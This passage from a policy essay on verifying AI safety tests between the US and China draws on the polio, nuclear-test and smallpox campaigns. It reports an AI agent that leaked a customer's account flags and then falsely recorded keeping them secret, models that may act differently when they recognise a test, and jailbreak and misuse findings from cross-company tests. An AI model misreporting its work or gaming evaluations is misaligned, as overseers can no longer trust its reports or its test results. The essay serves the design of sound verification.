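Baek and colleagues conclude that independent teams have difficulty reproducing each other's scores. Model B's results on Singapore's tasks support this, as they differed by 23 points between the two institutes. But nearly all of that gap came from how well the model completed the tasks. It handled data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's. Across all three models and both sets of tasks, the two institutes' figures for fully safe runs never differed by more than 8 points.

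Two teams with separate software reached similar findings on safety, and both found Model B the safest, which is encouraging for a US-China test. But the teams were partners with no reason to distrust each other, and they had agreed on detailed criteria in advance.

Those criteria also made the AI judge more reliable. It answered narrow questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software), instead of deciding whether the email contained "sensitive information". When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Because a run could have several criteria, agreement on every criterion was lower, at 91.7% of runs in Singapore's sample, but still much better than in the third exercise.

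The institutes also tracked how often an agent never reached the point where it could leak anything. If an agent fails to write an email, it can't leak a secret in it, but counting that as safe would repeat the problem that already immune children caused in the Soviet polio trial. For Model C on Korea's own tasks, 19.1% of the safety criteria could not be judged for this reason.

Agents' own accounts of their work were unreliable. In one run, an agent noted that it must not tell a customer about the warning flags on the account. It then told the customer about them, and afterwards recorded that it had kept them secret. Testers therefore need to see the messages an agent sends, but a partner may be reluctant to share them if the model is private.

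### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI accessed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models so that these would not block the tests.

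OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaking less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided many false statements but also made them less useful. A company could present that result as caution or as failure, depending on whether it counted false statements or refusals.

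The comparison was not entirely fair because, in one test, OpenAI reused attacks that its red-teamers had developed against its own models. Claude might have resisted these and still had other weaknesses that nobody looked for. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against drawing broad conclusions.

Anthropic published the other half of the exercise on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, among other things. Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

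OpenAI said that the problems Anthropic found largely matched its existing research priorities. It valued the outside confirmation and some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios. But both companies tested only released models, so the exercise could improve later models but could not stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

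OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing while they cooperated on safety testing. Anthropic later cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing*. Those terms forbid customers from using Claude to improve rival products. A safety tester and a competitor may need much the same access, and a developer can't always tell them apart by their requests.

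The companies discussed another test in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed. The proposed binding contract, described in Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, would have let each company test models the other already sold, but not unreleased ones, and would have barred each from keeping the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage.

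The two companies still cooperated to some extent. In September OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But they failed to complete a deal to test products that their customers could already use, even though both are American companies subject to the same courts. An American company and a Chinese tester would have no court that both trusted to enforce a promise to delete data.

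### Distillation

The main American objection to giving Chinese testers access is probably the risk of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without having its weights. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

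In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

A large safety test can closely resemble distillation. Running the 300,000 tasks needed to show that an agent leaks data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks would also give a competitor a large set of training examples. The records most useful to testers, which show every step of the agent's work, are also among the most useful to a competitor.

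The partners could reduce this risk by keeping the answers on the developer's computers and giving the testers only the judge's verdicts and a small sample of answers to check. The testers would then have to trust the developer to run the test honestly, which a rival doubts. The partners could also choose tasks that teach a model little, such as arranging meetings.

### Export controls

Export controls affect AI testing both as law and as a bargaining issue. The American restrictions on advanced AI chips limit the computing power that Chinese testers can use to run large models, though they don't forbid discussions of testing.

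US chip export controls have also distracted from safety talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Some people have since discussed a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, describes a Chinese state media article that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

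On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

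Under this draft, American testers could probably use a Chinese model through its public interface without an export licence, but they might need Chinese approval to run a private model on their own computers. American companies, by contrast, worry about what Chinese users can learn through the interface alone. A rule that both sides test each other's models in the same way would therefore put more strain on the Americans, even though it sounds fair.

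Open models avoid most of these problems, but access to them may not last. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worries that American researchers could lose access to Chinese models, which he says would be a "big problem for doing research".

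## Checking a rival's results

When a rival has run a test alone, outsiders have to decide whether to believe figures they did not collect. American virologists faced this decision in June 1959, when Soviet researchers presented early results from their polio trial at a conference in Washington. The figures were very good, and few Americans had seen how Soviet doctors gathered them.

Vargha writes that the Americans wanted to know whether they could trust the Russians, whether the numbers were false, and whether the vaccine worked. These questions need different kinds of evidence, since honest doctors can run a trial that proves little, and a vaccine can work even if someone has falsified some of the figures. Sabin felt that many of his Western colleagues considered only the first question. According to Scientific American, he complained that their usual reaction, seldom expressed in public,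 was that "you can't trust anything those people do".

### How a Yale virologist came to inspect the trial

John Paul, a polio expert at Yale University and a close friend of Sabin, proposed an inspection. He recommended his colleague Dorothy Horstmann to WHO and also wrote about her to Chumakov, whose work she would examine, so Chumakov knew of the plan in advance. WHO had coordinated polio research since 1954 and was happy to send her.

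WHO also had its own reason to check the Soviet results. Horstmann (1991) recalled in *The Sabin live poliovirus vaccination trials in the USSR, 1959* that WHO favoured going ahead with large trials of live vaccine while others were still sceptical of the Soviet claims. It asked her to review how Soviet researchers had designed and carried out the vaccinations, and how reliable their results were. The arrangement probably suited both governments, because Soviet officials could admit a WHO representative instead of an American investigator, and Americans would hear from one of their own specialists.

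Horstmann knew polio very well. The National Academy of Sciences' *Dorothy M. Horstmann* credits her with showing that poliovirus regularly enters patients' blood before they fall ill and that they excrete it for weeks afterwards.

She was not completely independent. Polio Place, a website on the history of polio, lists a paper by her, Paul and two colleagues on their own trial of one of Sabin's strains in an Arizona village. It appeared in September 1959, while she was in the Soviet Union. A hostile critic could have said she wanted the vaccine to succeed. But someone who had never worked with a live vaccine would have been a poor inspector, and there were few others to choose from.

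### Seven weeks in the autumn of 1959

Horstmann visited the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia between 26 August and 17 October 1959. Franklin dates the Soviet part from 30 August to 11 October, with visits to Moscow, Leningrad, Tashkent and Riga. Her visit fell during the polio season, so if vaccinated children were falling ill, doctors should have been seeing them. However, these cities were in only three of the fourteen republics in the trial, and her hosts knew when she was coming.

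She could examine the laboratories, the organisation of the vaccinations and the system for finding and reporting polio cases. She found the laboratory work to be of a high standard and the facilities adequate. She saw no reason to doubt the surveillance of cases, and judged the vaccine safe.

She based part of her argument on how the Soviet Union ran its health service. She wrote that such a large programme needed a medical service "organized almost on a military basis", particularly for tracking disease. Vargha points out that this argument used a familiar Western picture of communism, with a central state and obedient citizens, as a reason to believe the results.

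This is a good argument that Soviet doctors could find polio cases, since a service that could deliver sweets containing vaccine to millions of people could probably also track paralysed children. It's a weaker argument that they reported what they found, because officials who control a health service from the top can also order its doctors to keep quiet.

An inspector would also struggle to spot a questionable diagnosis. Smorodintsev's decision that a paralysed child in Leningrad had probably caught polio before vaccination would have looked much like any other entry in the records. In 1959 no laboratory could tell whether a paralysed child had the vaccine virus or the ordinary one. Horstmann could therefore establish only that a competent service had not noticed the vaccine doing harm, not that the vaccine was harmless.

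### Why she could not settle effectiveness

Horstmann was much more cautious about whether the vaccine prevented polio. Many people in the trial had already received Salk's vaccine, and little time had passed since they took Sabin's. She wrote that the marked fall in cases in republics using the oral vaccine suggested that it "may have played a significant role".

A longer visit would not have helped her much, because the Soviet trial had no planned comparison group. Without one, she couldn't separate the effect of Sabin's vaccine from that of Salk's, or from a naturally light polio year. Nobody had collected the evidence she needed, so her hosts were not hiding it. In an earlier article on the same events, Vargha notes that people at the time disagreed about whether to call the Soviet work a trial, an extensive campaign or a mass vaccination.

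Horstmann's report circulated widely but was never published, and later accounts of it differ. Distillations' *Political Ills* (2016) calls it "rather noncommittal", while Horstmann remembered "a positive endorsement of the findings". Each description fits part of the report. She endorsed the way Soviet doctors had run the programme and their claim that the vaccine was safe, but left open whether it was effective. By 1991 the vaccine had virtually eliminated polio from the United States, which may explain why she remembered the endorsement.

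### The challenge in Washington

Experts on live polio vaccines held two easily confused meetings in Washington. The Pan American Health Organization's *Live poliovirus vaccines* (1959) dates the first to 22-26 June 1959, two months before Horstmann left. The same organisation's *Papers presented and discussions held* (1960) dates the second to 6-10 June 1960.

The best-known confrontation over the Soviet data happened at the second meeting. Franklin and Distillations both place it at the 1960 conference, and Vargha places it after Horstmann's report. An American scientist, whom Franklin identifies as Charles Armstrong, questioned whether the data from Soviet epidemiological teams were reliable. A Soviet delegate, the deputy health minister according to Distillations, answered that "we in the Soviet Union love our children" and said that Soviets cared for them as much as anyone else did.

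Franklin reports that the Soviet delegation received a standing ovation and that Horstmann's report had already convinced the researchers there. Distillations reports that the Americans dismissed and belittled the Soviet work. Both may have happened over the five days.

The delegate did not say how the teams had counted cases, but did make a reasonable point about motive. Soviet officials were giving the vaccine to their own country's children, including those of the scientists in charge, so they would have been among the first to suffer if the safety figures were false. That makes fraud less likely, though not honest error. AI developers have a weaker motive to report safety results honestly when most of the people a faulty model could harm live in other countries.

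### From the inspection to an American licence

WHO's polio committee reviewed both vaccines in 1960, and a majority supported using live vaccine in national programmes. Its members included Paul, who had proposed the inspection, Zhdanov from the Soviet Union, and Vilém Škovránek, who had helped run the Czechoslovak trials. They knew the evidence well, but several were judging work they had taken part in. The committee also reported that countries near the mass trials were worried about the vaccine virus crossing their borders.

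American officials reached their own decision that summer. The US surgeon general, Burney (1960), in *Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, announced on 24 August that live vaccine was suitable for use in the United States. His advisory committee based its choice of strains on three kinds of evidence:

- how much damage each strain did to the nervous systems of monkeys
- whether it entered the blood of people who swallowed it
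- what had happened in field trials

The committee called the monkey test the most important laboratory criterion available. Researchers injected each strain into monkeys' brains and looked for damage, and Sabin's strains did less harm than any other extensively used strains. American laboratories could repeat the test without trusting anyone in Moscow. But scientists could only assume that a strain that was mild in monkeys would also be mild in people.

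The committee also criticised the field evidence. In most mass campaigns, nearly everyone who could catch polio took the vaccine at the same time, so the vaccine virus had few chances to pass between unvaccinated people. Other campaigns took place in seasons when polioviruses spread poorly. If only some children in an American town took the vaccine, the virus might pass through a long chain of others and regain its power to paralyse. Even perfectly accurate Soviet figures would not have resolved this concern. The committee's solution was to vaccinate whole communities in a planned programme.

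The American authorities did not fully license the vaccine until 1962. Vargha writes in her book that licensing took them over three years, and in her earlier article that it took almost three. The difference may come from the starting date, since the Public Health Service had set up its committee on live vaccines in 1958. Some of the delay had little to do with distrust. Burney expected no substantial supplies before the middle of 1961, because each manufacturer first had to show that it could make the vaccine safely.

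### What persuaded the doubters

Horstmann gave her report much of the credit. According to Franklin, she said that its favourable verdict revived interest in Sabin's vaccine and made a large American field trial possible. She was there and knew the people involved, but she was judging the importance of her own work. Burney's statement lists the 1960 conferences in Moscow, Washington and Copenhagen as sources of information but does not mention her report.

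Other evidence was easier for Americans to check. When Smorodintsev claimed that putting the vaccine into sweets would weaken it, Chumakov sent samples to Sabin and to Roderick Murray at the US National Institutes of Health, who confirmed it was still potent. Murray probably also chaired Burney's committee, although the printed statement gives the chairman's first name as Robert.

In April 1960 about 200,000 people in and around Cincinnati, mostly young children, took Sabin's vaccine. According to UC Libraries, researchers at the June conference reported on live vaccines in Israel, Japan, South Africa and the Belgian Congo, though not all of them had used Sabin's strains.

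The inspection seems to have mattered mainly because it made the Soviet results respectable enough to consider alongside evidence that Americans could check themselves. The large number of people vaccinated did not persuade the sceptics, because they distrusted the source that reported it.

### Measuring a rival's explosion

Thirty years later, the same two countries tried a more direct method on a more sensitive subject, nuclear weapons testing. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The two sides could not settle the dispute from seismic signals alone, because an explosion of a given size shakes the ground more in some kinds of rock than in others.

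In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they could calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules for such measurements, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty finally came into force.

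Horstmann had to work from her hosts' records and explanations, whereas the nuclear scientists brought their own instruments. But they measured only one explosion, which the host had chosen and announced, so they learned nothing directly about earlier or secret tests. The experiment mainly showed that the method worked and that each side could tolerate the other's equipment on its test site.

AI testers could use either approach, reviewing a developer's records or running their own test software at the developer's site. In both cases they need to know that the tested model is the one people use, that its developer did not have the questions in advance, that nobody altered the results, and that the model did not behave differently because it was being tested.

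### Is it the same model?

Virologists also had trouble establishing what a strain was and where it came from. Franklin recounts that in 1944 Smorodintsev sent American colleagues what he believed was a new strain of encephalitis virus, but tests proved him wrong. In 1958 he presented a "Leningrad vaccine" as his own. Chumakov suspected that it came from the strains Sabin had sent two years earlier, and Smorodintsev eventually admitted in a letter to Sabin that it did.

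The usual tool for checking whether an AI model has changed is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a string of 64 characters however large the file is. Changing even one of the model's weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and no one has published a method for making a different file with the same fingerprint.

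The developer would give the partner the model's fingerprint before the test, which is safe because the fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. On the day of the test, an inspector would calculate the fingerprint of the file loaded on the test computers and compare it with the one the developer gave. Some months later, an inspector could choose a few of the computers that serve customers and repeat the check there.

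The weak point is the computer that does the calculation, because a dishonest developer could take the fingerprint from one file and run another. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded, but then the inspector has to trust the company that made the chip. American and Chinese inspectors may not trust chips from each other's countries, and would then have to visit in person with equipment that both sides had examined.

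A model's behaviour also depends on things such as its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it can use, so the developer should provide fingerprints for these too. Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. The simplest way to avoid this mismatch is to test the version that customers will get.

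### Did the developer have the questions?

A developer who has the questions can train a model to answer them well, on purpose or by accident.

Fingerprints help here as well, provided that the partners do things in the right order:

1. The testers write their questions, add a long random number to the file, and publish its fingerprint.
2. The developer finishes the model and publishes the model's fingerprint.
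3. The testers open the questions and run the test.
4. Afterwards they show the question file to an agreed checker, who calculates its fingerprint again.

The final check proves that the testers did not swap in harder questions after seeing the model, and the model's fingerprint proves that the developer did not retrain it after seeing the questions. Without the random number, an outsider who guessed the contents of the file could confirm the guess by calculating its fingerprint.

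This procedure doesn't stop someone from passing the questions to the developer before the model is finished. To check for leaks, the testers could write a second set of equally difficult questions and have different people hold each set. If a model passes 80% of the first set and 55% of the second, somebody has probably leaked the first, or the two were not equally difficult. Trying both sets on several other models would help to tell which.

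Testers also need new sealed questions for each test if it runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can record every question. New questions are fairly easy to produce for the test of whether AI agents leak private data, since a computer can fill new mailboxes with invented names and salaries. Specialists need much longer to write questions about hacking or biology.

### Did anyone change the results?

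If a Chinese developer runs thousands of tasks and reports the outcomes to an American partner, or the reverse, the partner can check the results without repeating every task. It can rerun a random sample and compare the outcomes.

The arithmetic is the same as for rare vaccine harm. If a fraction *f* of the reported results is false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen results are all genuine is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5% false, the chance for 59 results is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so re-running 59 gives the partner a slightly more than 95% chance of finding at least one false result. With 1% false, the partner needs to re-run 299 for about the same chance. If the test is large, the number of re-runs needed hardly depends on its size, so 59 are enough to detect 5% false results in a test of 5,000 tasks or 500,000.

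The two sides should choose the sample together, and only after the developer has handed over a fingerprint of the complete results. So that neither side controls the choice, each can write down a secret number, again add some random text, and give the other a fingerprint of the two combined. They then reveal the numbers and use their sum to select the tasks.

Re-running tasks is a good way to detect a substantial change to a score, because a developer has to falsify 5% of all results to cut a reported leak rate from 10% to 5%. It works poorly when the developer hides a few rare but serious failures. If an agent leaked data in only 3 of 300,000 tasks and the developer recorded all three as safe, the partner would have to re-run about 190,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one. Smorodintsev's decision about a single child in Leningrad raised this kind of problem.

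### When honest results change

These checks assume that an honest result will come out the same way twice, but with AI models it often doesn't. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so an agent may leak a password on one run but not on the next. In the international network's hacking tests, repeated attempts often ended differently. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove cheating, and the partner has to judge whether there are more mismatches than chance would explain.

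Suppose one honest result in ten changes when someone runs the task again. In 59 re-runs, the partner should expect about 6 mismatches from an honest developer. If the developer has falsified 5% of the results, the partner should expect about 8, a difference that chance alone easily produces.

The table compares how many re-runs the partner needs in the two situations to have a 95% chance of detecting the fraud. In the last column, the partner also accepts a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest developer.

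| Share of results that are false | Re-runs needed if honest results never change | Approximate re-runs needed if one honest result in ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 200 |
| 5% | 59 | 700 |
| 1% | 299 | 16,000 |

Even then, the partner learns only that something is wrong with the results as a whole. Running each selected task ten times could reveal more. If the developer reported that the agent handled a task safely, but the agent leaks data in nine of the ten repeats, the reported result deserves an explanation. If the agent passes a task about half the time, no number of repeats will show whether the developer reported the original run honestly.

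A better remedy is to remove the randomness by fixing the settings and the starting number that determine the model's random choices. Large models may still give slightly different answers, because computers round numbers in ways that can depend on how many requests they process together. An inspector with access to the model can also feed a recorded answer back into it and check how likely the model was to choose each word. An edited answer, or one from a different model, would probably contain words that this model would hardly ever choose there.

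The partners can also agree on what the agent wrote but disagree on whether it counts as a leak. Re-running the task won't settle that. They need to set narrow criteria before they start and have people from both sides separately mark a sample of answers.

### Did the model behave differently because of the test?

Fingerprints and re-runs can't detect evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will probably do so again when the partner repeats the test. The fingerprint would match, and the re-run would confirm the original result.

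For example, if a model considers in 96% of test scenarios that it might be in a test, it has not necessarily concluded that it is in one or behaved better as a result.

But a rate that high would leave testers with very few scenarios for comparison. In 200 scenarios, the model would fail to consider the possibility in only about eight. Even if it leaked data in 10% of scenarios where it suspected nothing, testers would have a 43% chance of seeing no leaks in those eight.

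There are several ways to test for evaluation awareness, and each leaves a gap:

- **Reading the model's reasoning:** Testers search the notes that a model writes while working for remarks about being in a test. This is cheap, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.
- **Asking the model to tell tests from real use:** Testers show it a mixture of records from both and ask which is which. If it does no better than guessing, the tests are realistic. If it does well, testers still don't know whether it acts on what it notices.
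- **Changing the clues:** Testers give the model the same task in two versions, one with an obviously invented company and one with convincing details. If it leaks less in the artificial version, the clues are affecting its behaviour. If it leaks equally in both, it may have ignored the clues or recognised both versions as tests.
- **Altering the model's internal activity:** Researchers look for a pattern inside the model that appears when it recognises a test, weaken the pattern, and run the tasks again. They need very close access to the model, and the change may affect other behaviour too.
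- **Comparing with ordinary use:** Testers check whether the model leaks as rarely in real work as it did in the test. This is the most direct evidence, but the records contain real people's messages.

The paired versions would be the easiest for a US-China test to use, since testers need only send requests and read the answers. Each side could write half the pairs and seal them, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to recognise one team's style. If the model leaked in 2% of the artificial tasks and 9% of the convincing ones, the partners should report both figures and treat 9% as the lowest plausible estimate for real use, because the model may have recognised some of the convincing tasks as tests too.

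## Common standards and a neutral host

Two partners can check each other's results on a single test by rerunning samples and comparing fingerprints. A programme with many contributors also needs a common standard and somebody to apply it. When WHO began its intensified smallpox campaign in 1967, dozens of laboratories were making vaccine by different methods, and often only the producer tested it. Within six years, nearly all the batches WHO's testers received passed, although WHO had no legal power over the producers.

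### The survey of 1967

Technicians measured a batch's strength by putting diluted vaccine on a membrane inside a fertilised hen's egg and counting the white spots, or pocks, that the virus produced. WHO wanted at least 100 million pock-forming units per millilitre, even after the dried vaccine had spent four weeks at 37 °C.

In February 1967 WHO sent a questionnaire about their smallpox vaccine to 77 laboratories in 52 countries, and 59 replied. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), a chapter of WHO's official history, reports that 31 laboratories said their last three batches had all met the standard for initial strength, but only 16 said the same about heat stability. These were the laboratories' own figures, and many laboratories tested their vaccine poorly, for example by vaccinating ten children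 and counting how many reacted.

WHO then had vaccine samples from twenty laboratories tested independently. The laboratories probably chose vaccine they expected to pass, but 22 of the 35 batches intended for the campaign failed. WHO concluded that at most a tenth of the vaccine in use in countries with smallpox met its requirements. Henderson (2009), in *Smallpox--the Death of a Disease*, recalled that a lot of the vaccine was plain liquid with no virus.

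WHO had tested donated vaccine before 1967, but so slowly that the results were of little use. A small office in Geneva, whose staff often travelled, passed the samples to a laboratory in Copenhagen, which usually tested them only when it was testing its own vaccine. Producers sometimes waited more than a year for results. A similar delay would make an AI test worthless, because the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

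Most vaccine never reached Copenhagen for testing. WHO officials thought gifts between countries were not their concern, so they did not test the roughly 700 million doses that the Soviet Union gave directly to Afghanistan, Burma, India and other countries between 1961 and 1966.

WHO had no laboratories of its own. It contracted with two national laboratories, Connaught in Toronto and the National Institute of Public Health at Bilthoven in the Netherlands. From 1968 it asked every producer in the campaign to send them samples.

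### A manual for every producer

At least 20 producers were supplying substandard vaccine, too many for WHO to send each one an experienced adviser, so it decided to write a manual instead. In March 1968 specialists from laboratories in Toronto, Moscow, Bilthoven, Prague and Philadelphia met in Geneva for five days. They then travelled together to the Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations and to Wyeth Laboratories, a company in Philadelphia, to watch both make vaccine and to examine their production data. By 30 March they had agreed on the manual's text.

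CSIS names Britain instead of Czechoslovakia among the five countries behind the manual. The difference probably comes from the unusual role of the Lister Institute in London, which led the field in freeze-dried vaccine. The institute sold vaccine to fund its research, and it refused to let the group visit because it might have to reveal trade secrets. But it let the head of its vaccine department, Colin Kaplan, act as a consultant, and the group's first working paper relied mainly on Lister methods. AI companies with secrets to protect could likewise lend a specialist to the people writing a test without letting those people visit.

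The manual described the old way of growing the virus, on the skin of calves or sheep. Some laboratories already used eggs or cell cultures, but producers in poorer countries knew the animal method, and the newer vaccines did not yet withstand heat well. WHO never officially published the manual but sent it to any laboratory that wanted to make the vaccine.

WHO was strict about the finished vaccine and flexible about most other things. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* explains that the campaign's planners had learned from the malaria campaign and gave countries principles instead of fixed rules. They labelled the campaign handbook a draft so that staff would feel free to change it.

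### Checking the test itself

Producers and the reference laboratories sometimes got different results for the same vaccine. WHO's instructions had called for eggs of "about 12 days' incubation", and some laboratories used eggs a day older or younger. Alan Bernstein of Wyeth found that eggs one day too young could give a quarter of the correct figure, and eggs one day too old could give two and a half times the correct figure. WHO then set the age at exactly 12 days and fixed the amount of vaccine to put in each egg.

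The American, British and Singaporean institutes had much the same experience when two unnoticed software settings led to different scores for the same AI model. Vaccine testers also had a reference vaccine to help in such cases. Bilthoven made a large batch of known strength and sent samples to producers who asked for them. If a laboratory got the wrong figure for the sample, its method was at fault. American and Chinese testers could likewise compare scores on a model with public weights before either tested anything sensitive.

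WHO also needed a faster heat test, because the existing one held up deliveries for four weeks. Isao Arita of the smallpox unit compared 139 batches and found that those that started strong enough and kept enough of their strength after an hour at 100 °C always passed the four-week test. After 1969, the Bilthoven laboratory used the quick test first and ran the four-week test only on batches that failed. Vaccine from Iran and Bangladesh regularly failed the quick test but usually passed the four-week test, for reasons nobody understood, so the laboratory stopped using the quick test on it. An automated judge of AI answers could similarly work as a first screen, if people reviewed the failures and watched for groups of answers that it repeatedly failed by mistake.

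The two laboratories passed 36% of the batches they tested in 1967, 78% in 1969 and 94% in 1973. Part of the rise came from producers who gave up. WHO tried without success to help Nigeria, for instance, and Ethiopia, Rwanda and Zaire stopped making vaccine after poor results.

### The faulty Soviet batches

Fenner and colleagues say only that a few Soviet batches, all tested before 1971, failed, and that a few Swiss batches failed in 1972. Both countries were major donors, so the failures worried WHO. After an intensive review of procedures, both laboratories regularly met the standard.

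Henderson had to raise the matter with Moscow from a weak position. When a country with smallpox used bad vaccine, he could tell it that WHO would not support its programme until the vaccine improved, and this usually worked. But the Soviet Union did not need WHO's support. WHO could have refused the Soviet vaccine, but the campaign needed it.

Henderson chose to deal with the problem in private. CSIS describes quiet conversations with his Soviet counterparts that led to a solution. Manela found some of the background in Henderson's report on a July 1967 visit to Moscow to discuss the programme and in a confidential memorandum of October 1968. In the memorandum, Henderson told a WHO colleague that problems with the Soviet side should be "resolved quietly and effectively" and should "not be openly discussed". He also worked with Soviet officials to set up and maintain quality controls for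 their vaccine.

None of these accounts records how many doses the faulty batches contained, whether anyone received them, or exactly what Henderson told his hosts. This makes it hard to judge how serious the failures were, and whether the 1967 visit dealt with them or mainly with other business.

### Quiet correction or public disclosure

Quiet correction worked in that Soviet vaccine improved and kept arriving. A public dispute might have stopped the donations or led Soviet officials to defend the bad batches. Henderson could also show that the Soviets had not been singled out, because the Dutch and Canadian laboratories tested everyone's vaccine the same way and also found weak batches from Switzerland, the United States and Canada.

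A government that had received weak vaccine had good reason to want to know, since it might need to vaccinate people again. With smallpox, there was some protection against weak vaccine going unnoticed, because a successful vaccination leaves a visible sore within days, so a vaccinator who came back could see who needed another. People who use an AI agent have no similar way to see that it is leaking their data.

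Secrecy also requires a great deal of trust in whoever keeps the secret. Henderson seems to have used secrecy to get better vaccine, but a weaker official could have used it to please a donor, and outsiders could not have told the difference.

The partners in a joint AI test could report a failure to the developer before publishing it. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they describe it publicly. The partners could adopt a similar limit, then publish what went wrong and whether the developer had fixed it. If a model is already harming users, the partners should warn them at once. Publishing only yearly totals, without names, would embarrass fewer people, but each country has so few leading developers that most readers would guess who had failed.

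### Who supplied what

The Soviet Union gave mainly vaccine, about 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979 according to CSIS. Most of it went directly to other governments. From 1967 onwards, 27 countries donated 465 million doses through WHO, and 298 million of these (64%) were Soviet. Fenner and colleagues also record that the Soviet Union pledged 25 million doses to WHO in 1958 and delivered them between 1960 and 1964. That is much less than the 25 million a year reported in other accounts.

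The United States gave money and more than 100 technical staff. It donated only 2.4 million doses through WHO, but American industry contributed an important tool. Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth had invented a two-pronged needle that held exactly one dose of vaccine between its prongs. It used a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, so each Soviet vial could protect four times as many people. Villagers could learn to use it in minutes, and Wyeth charged no royalties on needles made for WHO.

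The two contributions are difficult to compare in money because vaccine was so cheap. WHO valued its 465 million donated doses at $8.5 million, or less than two cents each. At that price, the 1.4 billion Soviet doses would be worth about $26 million, not far below the $32 million the United States spent.

Countries other than the two superpowers paid for much of smallpox eradication. By CSIS's count, 40 of them gave $28 million of the $64 million in international contributions, with a large share from Sweden. The Center for Global Development puts international contributions higher, at $98 million, and estimates that the countries with smallpox spent $200 million themselves, or about two thirds of the total cost.

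### Counting cases

The campaign also needed a common way to report smallpox. Henderson's staff asked every hospital and health centre for a weekly count, sometimes sent by messenger. After about 18 months they were receiving roughly 90% of the reports. Small teams then went to each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it.

Regular reports could still be badly wrong. In 1973 health workers in India began searching house by house for smallpox cases. One state had been reporting about 500 cases a week, but the searchers found 10,000, Henderson told WHO in a 2008 interview. Later searches covered every house in the country, and a separate team checked the work. Searchers who had missed more than a tenth of the houses had to start again. *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme* (Henderson, 1987) counts this kind of quality control, of people's work as well as of vaccine,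 among the campaign's main lessons.

Better searching for smallpox made India look worse for a time, and some governments preferred to avoid looking worse. Somalia's president suppressed reports of the disease because he was embarrassed that his country was the last to have it. The new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents could have the same problem, because the country that searches harder will have more to report. The two sides would need to report how they searched as well as what they found.

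Laboratories in both superpowers confirmed doubtful cases. The Moscow institute and the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of specimens from the field, so neither side depended entirely on the other's diagnosis.

### Proving that smallpox was gone

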